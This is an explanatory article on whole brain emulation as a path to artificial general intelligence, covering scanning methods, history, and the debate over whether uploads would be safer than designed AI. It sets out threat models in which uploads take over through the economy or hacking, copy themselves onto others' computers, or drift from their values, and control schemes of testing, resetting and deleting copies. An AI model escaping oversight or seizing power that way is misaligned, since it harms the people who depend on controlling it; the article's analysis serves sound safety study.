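# Mind uploading as a route to artificial general intelligence, and whether uploaded minds would turn hostile

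## What mind uploading is and how it could lead to AGI

Mind uploading is the idea of moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Researchers working towards it call it whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines this as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, when run, it does what that brain would have done. Later work still builds on this definition. The mind running on a model of a human brain is called an upload, an emulated person or, by some authors, an "em", and nobody has made one yet.

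Mind uploading is part of the study of advanced AI because an upload would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Its makers would create it by copying an existing intelligence. People disagree about whether this would be safer than designing a machine mind from scratch.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can reproduce the low-level workings of another closely enough to run its programs. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it mathematically from "simulation". They represent a brain by an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also takes in the inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The brain's outward behaviour is a function of that state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and rules F and G. The model simulates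 the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

No model of a brain could meet that standard exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between two copies can grow until the copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that anything the upload does is something the original might have done.

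A chatbot that imitates a person fails even the softer test. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe a large language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the diarist's style and repeat her opinions. If asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of her brain. An emulation would either have the memory itself or report that it had none. More data narrows the gap in ordinary conversation, and Schons grants in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a language model with enough of a person's writing and speech will excel at imitating them. The difference should show up in situations unlike the training data, which are the ones that matter when deciding whether to trust the system.

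### Recording, mapping and running a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model from both.

Researchers record neural activity while the animal or person is alive. Electrodes pick up the electrical spikes of hundreds to a few thousand neurons with millisecond timing. Optical methods, which make neurons glow when they are active, follow far more neurons (about a million in mouse cortex) but miss many individual spikes. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch what changes elsewhere, which reveals causes as well as correlations. They use the recordings to set the parameters that a wiring diagram doesn't specify, and later to check whether the finished model behaves as it should.

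To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and image every one. Software then traces each neuron from section to section while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or junctions, that join them. The standard instrument, the electron microscope, shows shapes but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and it keeps the molecular labels. Both methods destroy the brain, so a person uploaded this way leaves no living original.

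In the last step, modellers represent each neuron as a set of equations. The simplest equations describe a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while the most detailed describe the ion channels in the cell's membrane. The connectome specifies how the neurons are linked. Modellers tune the network until its activity matches the recordings, test it on recordings they held back, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body so that it can receive sensory input and control movement.

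The 2008 roadmap divided the task differently, into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating, with no separate step for recording activity in the living brain. The 2025 report treats recording as equally important because nobody can yet work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections alone. This is a problem for uploading humans, since the report expects single-cell recordings of large brains to stay patchy for the foreseeable future. It proposes learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then applying that relation to brains for which only the map exists.

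*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, divides the information needed to emulate a human into the state of that person's brain and the rules by which brains run. It roughly estimates the state at 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about two petabytes, based on 86 billion neurons joined by 170 trillion synapses, at about 100 bits per synapse. The rules are harder to estimate, especially over longer timescales. The biophysics of how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds is well established. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes to hours, and the brain grows and prunes connections over days to weeks, through molecular machinery that biologists understand much less well.

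Learning and memory depend on the rules for these slower changes, which are called update rules, or plasticity. (Sandberg and Bostrom use "update rules" more broadly, for whatever carries the brain from one moment to the next.) An emulation without them, called a frozen emulation, can react but cannot learn, because its synapses never change. The memo's guess is that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Schons includes the growth and pruning of connections in his minimum for a faithful emulation, which rules out frozen models. Forecasts of when emulation will arrive may refer to either kind, so it helps to check which one the forecaster had in mind.

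### Why copying a brain needs no theory of intelligence

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared uploading to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. For the brain, that language is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses and cells. With a good enough model of each part, a record of each part's state, and a list of the connections, an engineer could assemble the whole and get human-level intelligence without understanding how the brain produces it.

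Sandberg and Bostrom make the claim more cautiously. Builders would still need to understand enough to know which data to collect and whether a model works, but they would not need to know why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is.

The two authors also describe levels of success, with general intelligence achieved at a lower level than the emulation of a particular person. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and could learn as humans learn, without reproducing a particular person. An "individual" emulation would also keep most of one person's memories and skills. At a higher level, an emulation could fill a human job. This comes close to how forecasters now define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many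 domains, at least as well as humans. One emulated lawyer would not meet that definition. But her copies could train for other trades, and people with other skills could be uploaded, so the technology as a whole would meet it even if no single upload did.

All this rests on assumptions that experiments could overturn. The brain activity that affects behaviour must be computable, and some affordable computer must be able to run the model. The most vulnerable assumption is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level below which finer detail doesn't matter. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following every atom, but turbulent fluids have no such level. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect. In an informal poll at the workshop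 behind the roadmap, most of the experts placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of biological detail as an open question.

### Three routes to AGI

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with two other routes to AGI. The first, which he calls "de novo AGI", is AI built from scratch without copying a brain, and it needs computing hardware and AI research. Today's large language models fall into this category. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, likens them to aeroplanes, which fly without the feathers and muscles of birds. The second route, neuromorphic AI, borrows principles or circuits from the brain without reproducing any particular person.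 It also needs hardware, plus enough neuroscience to understand why the borrowed circuits work.

Emulation probably needs more hardware than neuromorphic AI, since it cannot skip the brain's details. It also requires exhaustive knowledge of the brain's parts, but much less insight into its design. Eth thinks it also needs nanoscale probes that can study synapses at work in a living brain, because so much of the brain's processing happens at scales smaller than a cell.

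A model of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. The two approaches share most of their tools, so a laboratory trying to upload people may learn how to build neuromorphic AI along the way. Sandberg and Bostrom welcomed partial brain emulations, which are working models of part of a brain, as useful milestones, but critics of the research worry about them.

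### What software adds to a human mind

An upload that could only do what its original did would be a major achievement in neuroscience but would have little economic or military importance. The larger hopes and fears about uploading come from what people can do to software but not to a brain.

The most important feature of uploads is that they could be copied, if the hardware lets someone read out an upload's state and write it into a second machine. The two uploads would start out identical and then diverge, and the copy would need no childhood or schooling. Hanson concluded that an upload population could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for it, as long as someone paid. He thought a group of uploads copied from one person, a copy clan, might be very loyal to one another, though he allowed that some would fight constantly. Copying also makes theft a much worse crime,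 because pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might turn it into millions of enslaved duplicates.

A stored copy also serves as a backup. Hanson expected near immortality for those who could afford it, and he expected uploads to travel over ordinary communication lines. Backups also mean that destroying the machine a hostile upload runs on would not reliably get rid of the upload.

Estimates of how fast an upload would think vary widely. Hanson analysed an upload that thinks about 260 times faster than a human and has a body seven millimetres tall so that its movements keep pace. Eth cites Hanson's later figure of about 1,000 times. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the first emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed. At 1,000 times, an uploaded researcher would do almost three years of thinking in a day. At five times,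 she would do a working week's worth, which is useful, but humans could probably still supervise her.

Editing is the hardest of these powers to reason about, because the porting argument doesn't cover it. An engineer who copied a mind without understanding it would not know what to change. Eth expects uploads to modify themselves far more easily than biological people could, and warns that every modification carries some risk of value drift, a gradual change in what a mind or a lineage of copies wants. He also suspects that the brain's messy architecture would limit how fast anyone could raise an upload's intelligence.

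### Where the idea came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) was an influential early account of uploading. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching a human brain would take ten trillion computer instructions a second, and he expected supercomputers to manage it in a little over twenty years. He thought that machine minds would then overtake ours and that uploading would let people keep up. The New York Review of Books quoted a passage in which a robot surgeon simulates a brain layer by layer, removing each layer in turn until the skull is empty; its reviewer found the vision horrific. In a 1994 essay, Hanson supposed instead that AI would prove hard and uploads would come first, and asked what an economy of copyable workers would look like. The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop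 in Oxford in May 2007, treated uploading as an engineering problem, with definitions, milestones and a list of assumptions to test. According to the roadmap, emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far off success was. Hanson's premise looks much weaker now that, as Schons writes, language models have surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks.

### The questions in dispute

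Sandberg and Bostrom put at the top of their ladder the questions of whether an upload would be the same person as the original and whether it would feel anything, but they did not try to answer them. Both questions matter a great deal to anyone thinking of volunteering. The safety arguments, however, depend mostly on behaviour, because an upload that acts as the original would have acted brings the same dangers and benefits whether or not it is conscious.

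Writers disagree about whether emulation would be a safer or more dangerous route to advanced AI than building it from scratch. Eth thinks it would be safer, because the first AGI would start out with human values and could help with the riskier step to more powerful machines. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished upload would be very helpful, but argues that a research programme would more probably get only partway and speed up dangerous AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that it will not, because emulations would arrive too late and cost too much.

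The other dispute is whether uploads would come into conflict with biological humans or with other civilisations. Those who expect conflict with humans argue that rapid copying would start a competition for work and resources, which the uploads most eager to multiply would win. Hanson predicted much of this competition but still thought humans would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, because total wealth would rise. Those who expect conflict with other civilisations think the same pressure to multiply would push uploads outward until they met one and fought it. Sceptics reply that minds living in software would gain little from a distant war, and that if they ran fast, every journey would seem longer to them.

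## The case for emulation first: advanced AI that begins as a person

People who want uploads to arrive before AI built from scratch usually doubt that anyone can reliably design a machine mind whose goals humans could live with. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Emulation seems to avoid it, because the builders would copy a mind that already has goals and could choose whose mind to copy.

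### The argument from inherited values

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Some humans have humane values: they care what happens to other people.
2. A faithful emulation of a person keeps her values, along with her memories and skills.
3. Human minds are generally intelligent, so a faithful emulation of one is too.
4. Therefore a faithful emulation of a humane person is an AGI that starts out aligned.

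The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of emulation. A model that does what a brain would have done makes the same choices, and people express their values through their choices. It is unclear how faithful a real emulation would be. O'Callahan (2013), making the argument on his blog, expects the copying to lose something, but points out that people with severe disabilities cope with losing senses or movement without going mad. He is confident that a benevolent, thoughtful person would still care about humanity afterwards. His comparison is incomplete, because someone who goes blind has lost an input to a working brain, whereas a poor emulation could get the brain's own processing wrong.

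The first premise is plainly false of some people, so supporters rely on choosing whom to upload. O'Callahan suggests copying particularly virtuous people. John (2016), in *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI*, asks whose brain that would be, since everyone's reasoning and judgement have flaws. Supporters can answer that an upload only has to be safer than a designed mind, whose goals might have nothing human in them.

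Emulation may also make it harder to cut corners. A company designing an AI from scratch can build something very capable with badly chosen goals, and may be tempted to if it is racing a rival. An emulation that works at all should have roughly the same motives as the original person, because the same copied circuits produce both abilities and values. A sloppy job might still produce a brain-damaged person, but supporters think that is less dangerous than a capable machine with alien goals.

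The conclusion applies only to how an upload starts out. The fullest early version of the case accepted that a world of uploads would not last and focused on what people could do with it in the meantime.

### Salamon and Shulman's platform for safe AGI

That version is a 2011 talk by Anna Salamon, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Both were then at the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) released the recording and transcript.

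Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* begins with four reasons to expect AGI to change the world very fast. Like an upload, an AGI could multiply by copying and move to faster machines. If enough hardware already exists when the first AGI appears, there could soon be billions of copies. Copies of one system should cooperate more easily than people do, and an AGI as good at research as its makers could work on improving itself.

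She then argued that this is dangerous because intelligent agents rearrange the world to suit their goals, and most rearrangements on such a scale would kill us. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and designed minds could differ far more, so she compared building a powerful AI that would leave us alone to threading a needle. She said uploads are more familiar to us and have our values. Showing a picture of marching soldiers, she conceded that this has its downsides.

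Salamon cautioned that a world of uploads would not be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, uploaded ones can design it faster, so such a world ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. Other things could upset it sooner. A copy clan might take over through the economy or by hacking, a dictator could keep people's goals fixed by restoring them from saved states, and long competition could erode values we care about. Salamon counted four outcomes that would last: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself), and an uncontrolled one. Business as usual isn't stable either, so she asked whether a period of uploads would improve the odds of the outcomes we want.

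She thought it probably would, mainly because developers in an arms race have a reason to drop safety work to move faster. Salamon imagined a leader four years ahead, the lead she said America had on the nuclear bomb. If the leader reached emulation first and could run uploads at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures. At about five times human speed, the highest speed forecast for early emulations in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the same lead gives twenty years.

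The leader could also supervise uploads more closely than any employer can supervise people. Testers could start the same person from the same saved moment again and again, learn how she behaves, and place her in a carefully chosen role. Salamon likened this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching. She admitted that the picture was dystopian and that moral objections might prevent it.

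Some advantages would remain without such controls. People who might live for ever could be more inclined to take the long view. Uploads would also speed up as computers did, so computers would never seem to them to get faster, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. In making this point, Salamon cited a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. In an abstract on the same question, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon added that fast uploads would supply more researcher thinking per unit of computing power, which she expected to favour AI designs that people understand over designs that rely on brute force.

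The abstract also mentions an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of respondents thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. People who attend such a workshop are hardly a neutral sample, and they voted years before the first large language models.

Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, since the science it needs would also speed up brain-like AI. She mentioned a different order, in which a partly controlled AGI produces the uploads, which then help to build a more sophisticated AGI. That order would suit a world in which AI is well ahead of emulation. She concluded only that the idea of accelerating emulation research was worth investigating.

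### Three uses for an upload

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes three proposed uses for uploads. The case for each comes mostly from other writers.

The most common proposal is to copy trusted people, especially AI safety researchers, and have them work out how to make AGI safe before it arrives. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how the copies might earn that trust. Testers would save an upload's state, then put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations while monitoring the software directly. What they learned about its motives would apply to every new copy made from that state. Because experience could later change a copy's values, each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with a fresh one.

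Research is an awkward job for such workers, because deleting a copy before its values drift also deletes what it has learned. Shulman suggests saving a new state once an upload has learned what a task requires. Testers would then have to examine that state too, and the original tests become less informative as the upload learns more.

Shulman's method suits inspectors better. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of uploads to check that neither was developing forbidden technology, and regularly reset the inspectors to earlier saved versions so that they carried no secrets home. That might slow the arms race that worried Salamon. Shulman also saw that a government could use the same method to staff a permanent totalitarian state with loyal copies.

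A more ambitious proposal is to enhance an upload step by step until it is superintelligent, in the hope that it stays humane because it began as a human. The brain's messy design, which Salamon compared to "spaghetti code", makes this difficult, but engineers might manage it by trial and error. Shulman describes trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, and altering the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but the few improved copies could become the template for the next round.

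Shulman was describing how uploads might become more productive. To produce an aligned superintelligence, the experimenters would have to check at every round that the uploads' values had survived, which is much harder than scoring a test of ability. Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. The experiment would also harm most of its subjects, who would be people.

In the least demanding proposal, researchers would study an upload as a working example of human values, in order to design other AI systems that respect them. They could ask an uploaded person the same question many times, restarting her from the same state each time so that she would not remember earlier attempts. A few uploads might be enough, although people's values differ and one person could be a poor guide to the rest. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that this is unnecessary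 in the short run, because language models already contain a rich picture of human values and researchers can interview living people. The memo does not assess whether uploads might have a role later, for instance in a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible.

### Whether uploads would help humanity keep up

Uploads, or "digital people" as some supporters call them, might make AI safer even if none of them did safety research. Developers need human judgement to check what their systems do, and human reviewers are slow. If uploads were fast and cheap to run, developers could consult a person far more often, though there is serious doubt that they would be cheap. AI would still have advantages over a society that included fast, copyable people, but smaller ones than it would have over ours.

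A weaker argument is that uploads might reduce the demand for AI, since they offer some of the same benefits. Uploads would need breaks and could object to how employers treated them, so companies would still want AI that did neither. A faster-growing economy would also have more money to spend on AI, even if it spent a smaller share.

A better argument is that uploads would create a demand for computer inspections, which could also look for dangerous AI. Criminal uploads could think very fast and copy themselves onto other people's computers. Law-abiding uploads, afraid of pirates, would have a strong motive to demand inspections of any computer large enough to run a person. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes giving uploads a direct part in a system that protects the world from unsafe AI. It argues that using a superintelligent AI as the guard instead would bring back all the control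 problems the guard was supposed to solve.

Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, made a case for it in a chapter called *Embracing Competitive Balance*. Later, at a Carboncopies workshop in March 2019, he asked whether uploading would let humanity keep pace with AI's growing abilities, but he also raised the possibility that a single malicious upload might gain power over everyone else. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises the workshop.

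Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds and helps run organisations working on AI risk, doubted that people could keep pace with AI. He said little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. He also suspected that uploads might gain some advantage by giving up part of their humanity. If so, the uploads that kept up with AI would have lost the values that made uploads attractive. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, told Koene that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineering it would be better.

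These replies seriously weaken the hope that uploads could compete with AI indefinitely, but they are less of a problem for Salamon's proposal, which only requires uploads to stay ahead long enough to build their successors safely.

### What practitioners hoped for in 2023

Recent progress in AI made the question more urgent. In May 2023, about thirty researchers in neuroscience, AI and AI safety met in Oxfordshire to discuss whether they could speed up emulation enough to matter. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the appeal as software intelligence that would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The plan could work only if AGI was not imminent, if a concerted effort could make emulation arrive much sooner, and if hurrying did not create other dangers.

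Participants hoped that work on emulation would yield better ways to oversee AI systems and to train them on human feedback. They thought uploads might, in the longer term, help solve alignment and give humans an edge over AGI. They also worried that the same research might speed up AI.

They disagreed most about how long it would take. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome thought someone could upload a human within five years, by 2028, and that scanning every synapse in a brain would take a year and cost less than $100 million. He expected transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to learn how the brain's structure works much as they had learned language. Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. One working group proposed a brain model that would include non-neuronal cells, and allowed fifty years to complete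 it. As of 2026, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, nobody has mapped the connectome of even a mouse.

Some of the disagreement was about biology. Renaud Jolivet, a cellular neuroscientist, complained that earlier speakers had ignored glia, cells that support neurons and also seem to take part in the brain's computation. No good computational models of glia exist. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated, and argued that signals outside the synapses matter more than most people assume. Correlation is weak evidence of direct signalling, because two neurons may both respond to a third. But Bentley also cited molecular studies in the worm, which found that most receptors for chemical signals are not across a synapse from the cells that release those signals. If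 human brains are similar, a wiring diagram leaves out a good deal that an emulation would need.

Others doubted the strategy. Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would have to cost no more than AGI to make economic sense. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She saw some use for uploads but worried that regulation and moral objections would cause delays. She also wanted researchers to keep their technical insights confidential.

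The workshop's grants show how early this work was. The three winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the top prize went to a survey of imaging methods. Sixty experts attended a follow-up in Berkeley in May 2024, and Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech, BCI and WBE for AI alignment* describes an agenda that included both brain-computer interfaces and emulation.

### Ten researchers, copied a hundred times

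People find the idea of copying researchers attractive because it would greatly multiply the work they could do. If ten AI safety researchers agreed to be uploaded, and a laboratory made a hundred copies of each and ran every copy at five times human speed, the copies would do 10 × 100 × 5 = 5,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year.

This assumes that an upload rests as much as a human colleague does. Shulman thinks uploads could need less rest if the laboratory saved a researcher at her freshest and started a new copy from that moment for each short task, and that this might multiply her output several times.

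In other respects the figure overstates the team's capacity. The thousand uploads are copies of only ten people, so they share those ten people's blind spots. Copying doesn't speed up work that has to happen in sequence, so a line of thought that would take one person twenty years would still take an upload four. Experiments on ordinary computers would not run any faster either, and an upload would experience a month-long training run as a five-month wait.

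The calculation also assumes that the emulations stay faithful as they learn. An emulation that couldn't learn would be useless for research. Each upload would go through five years of experience every calendar year, and the update rules must be accurate enough that after those five years she is still a competent researcher with recognisably the same values.

The laboratory must also have enough chips to run the uploads. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 top-end AI chips per upload, a team of 1,000 would need 20 million, about half of the world's projected stock at the end of 2026.

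Ten talented people must then be willing to undergo a destructive scan. Their copies must be willing to do the work and, under Shulman's scheme, to be deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. But as he notes, the question was about a person's successor. An upload facing deletion would have to take comfort in the survival of other copies of the same person, which is a lot more to ask. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* is an attempt to make both choices seem natural, and addresses the common objection that temporary copies are treated unfairly. A volunteer's copy would at least start out willing, though she might change her mind.

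If she did, the laboratory would face a conflict between safety and decent treatment. Saad (2025) argues that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. The difficulty is easy to see with uploads, because few people would accept subjecting a human employee to the repeated testing, resetting and deletion that would make an upload trustworthy.

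Finally, the plan depends on coordination, because the team's years of extra thinking are of little use if a rival builds AGI in the same calendar year without waiting for the results. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that uploads have no role in an unrestrained race, and that the best case for them depends on a global moratorium on further AI development. The thousand uploads would also have to keep to safety research themselves, even though the same skills would let them build AGI faster than anyone else.

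## The case against: partial brain emulations would speed up more dangerous AI

Someone could accept that uploads would be safer than machines designed from scratch and still oppose the research needed to make them. Researchers would learn a great deal about how brains produce intelligence long before they could upload a person, and AI developers could use that knowledge.

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, discusses this danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article published in The Conversation the same year, he wrote that a very good emulation might keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. Before that, he expected the technology to produce cruder emulations with distorted, "human-ish" minds. Even earlier, he thought, the work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

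Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three routes to AGI. Eth explains that it would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align with any chosen set of values. It would also lack safeguards found in the human brain, such as compassion, which a whole-brain emulation would inherit.

### One transition or two

Bostrom also worried that developing uploads first would make humanity survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. The first would be the arrival of uploads, and the second would come when someone built AI from scratch that outperformed them. If AI built from scratch came first, a well-aligned AI could manage the arrival of any uploads that followed.

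The comparison can be written as a sum. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if biological humans build advanced AI directly. Let e be the chance of catastrophe when uploads arrive, and b the chance when AI built from scratch later appears in a world that already has uploads. The total risk of the emulation-first path is then

e + (1 − e) × b

The factor (1 − e) is there because the second danger only matters if people survive the first. Developing emulation first is safer only if this total is smaller than a.

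Some invented numbers show how demanding that is. Suppose a is 30% and e is 10%. If uploads halve the later risk, so that b is 15%, the total is 10% + 0.9 × 15% = 23.5%, and emulation first is better. If they only reduce b to 25%, the total is 32.5%, and emulation first is worse. The two routes are equally risky when b is about 22%, so uploads would have to cut the risk from AI by more than a quarter just to offset the danger they bring.

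Eth accepts that a second transition would probably follow, but thinks uploads would manage it. He argues that they would handle it better than biological humans, largely because they would think faster and could be more intelligent. Salamon hopes that a leading project could use its extra thinking time on safety, which is another reason to expect a low b.

The calculation leaves out the spillover because it assumes that someone can choose which technology arrives first, when a funder can only change the odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 40% if neuromorphic AI comes first, 30% if AI built from scratch does, and 23.5% if emulation does. Each percentage point of probability that a research programme shifts from AI built from scratch to emulation lowers the overall risk by 0.065 points, while each point it shifts to neuromorphic AI raises the risk by 0.1 points. The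 programme therefore reduces the overall risk only if it adds more than about one and a half times as much to emulation's chances of coming first as it adds to neuromorphic AI's.

According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Mind uploading*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, participants at a 2011 AI workshop put the chance of neuromorphic AI arriving before emulation at 85%. They also leaned, by a very narrow margin, towards the view that speeding up emulation would increase the risk from AI. In the informal 2009 poll that Salamon cited, a vast majority had called emulation the safer route. The two results are compatible because emulations could be safe even if developing them is dangerous.

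### Why a half-finished programme could do harm

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* states the objection most thoroughly. Its author thinks finished uploads are probably worth their own considerable risks because of the danger from other kinds of AI.

In this argument, a "partial brain emulation" is a working model of any aspect of the brain that helps make people intelligent. The term also covers the tools and knowledge needed to build such a model. The model might not speak or think. A simulation of a single neuron would count if it stayed accurate over long periods.

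Partial emulations will come long before whole ones because some aspects of the brain are much harder to capture than others. Some regions are easier to reach, some cell types are more common, and the changes in a neuron over milliseconds are better understood than the changes over days. A big push on emulation would probably bring the easy parts sooner and leave the hard parts out of reach for years. Researchers could in principle skip the partial stage by spending 95% of a project building a scanner that yields no data, then switching it on and receiving a complete brain, but this is unlikely.

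The author next argues that AI developers would take up any partial result powerful enough to matter, because turning ideas about intelligence into working systems is their job and they are better equipped for it than neuroscientists. The author supports this with an account of AI safety research in which those who avoided the question of how AGI would work never found out how to make it safe, while those who publicly engaged with it sped up AI without solving alignment. Many people in the field would dispute that history, and the essay offers little evidence for it.

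Developers would also get the parts of the brain that improve AI before the parts that give people humane values. The author thinks an upload needs many features of the human brain to have such values, and that it would not even be safe to run without some of them, but a much smaller selection might be enough to improve an AI system. For example, someone who had worked out how the cortex learns could build that into a machine without any of the drives that make people care about each other.

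The author concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be "quite bad", while solving nearly all of them would be great. The percentages aren't meant literally, but the difference between partial and near-complete success matters a good deal to a funder. If a programme has a one in ten chance of finishing, the finished uploads would have to do more than nine times as much good as an unfinished programme does harm for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. The author expects most programmes to stall partway.

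### Copying without understanding

Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests that brain emulation might avoid this problem. If engineers can copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, they have no insight to share that would help others build more dangerous AI.

The essay accepts that a team could, in principle, upload a brain and learn almost nothing, if it had an imaginary scanner that recorded every atom and a computer able to simulate them all. A real team, though, would have to test its methods on small pieces of tissue, build models of single neurons and fill in missing data, often with machine learning. Even pure copying would produce dangerous tools, because the method could copy a patch of cortex well before it could copy a whole brain. An AI developer could then run many copies of the patch and train them.

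Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning and motivation, also thinks that copying without understanding is impractical. In reply to the essay, he points out that even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time if it simulates a chip transistor by transistor. A brain is far more complicated. Anyone who wants to run one at a useful speed will have to find simpler rules that produce the same behavior, and those rules are the insight that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

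One popular shortcut to brain emulation is to build a very good model of one neuron, or of one small column of cortex, and reuse it across the brain. This would make emulation easier, but it would also give AI developers a compact, general component to reuse in the same way.

Researchers could instead settle for a frozen emulation, on the grounds that the most dangerous secrets concern how brains learn. The essay's author guesses that it might behave accurately for up to thirty seconds but not for ten minutes, and that an emulated person who lasted only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model. Researchers would avoid the dangerous knowledge but lose most of the reason for making an upload.

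The remaining option is for a single well-funded project to work in secret and publish nothing until it has an upload. The author considers this implausible for such a large and long project. Staff would leave and take what they knew with them. Rivals could also benefit without stealing anything, since learning that a method works is often enough to start other people looking for it.

Nobody in this debate has solved the secrecy problem, but one of the essay's readers questioned whether it matters. The reader argued that AI companies are making good progress without neuroscience and will reach superintelligence anyway unless governments ban the work, in which case a leaked brain algorithm would be of no use to them.

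The author had two answers. First, under a ban, the main threat would come from small groups working on new ideas with modest computers, and emulation research would supply such ideas. Second, the plan to rescue humanity with uploads assumes that a human mind has some important ability that AI still lacks. If so, the first upload would put that ability into a computer, where others could take it. This second answer works well against people who want uploads for their intelligence. It works much less well against people who want uploads because they can be trusted, since a trustworthy upload could be valuable even if AI systems already matched it in every skill.

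The same reader proposed emulating flies first, then mice, then small primates, and checking each emulation before moving on, since an emulated mouse would not take over the world. The author replied that someone else could take the mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it. Nobody knows whether that would produce anything impressive, because nobody has a mouse emulation to try it on.

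### What would change the author's mind

The author says the conclusion would fail if emulation were easy enough to achieve in one step, if AI developers found partial emulations much harder to exploit than the author expects, or if a frozen emulation were both simple to build and useful.

A company might also discover the brain's dangerous algorithms on its own but not yet have used them to build a catastrophic AI. Emulation research would then reveal little dangerous knowledge that wasn't already known, and it could make sense to race to fill in the missing details and upload someone.

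The author admits that they are not an expert in neuroscience, formed many of these opinions recently, and did not look very hard for a research plan that would escape the criticism. They have a little sympathy for one exception, projects that map the brain's wiring without trying to work out how it learns.

### Byrnes on mapping the brain's drives

Byrnes defended such projects in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023; "x-risk" means existential risk). He is interested in the connectome, and he agrees with the essay that an organisation aiming at a complete human upload would probably do harm, so his argument does little to help most supporters of uploading.

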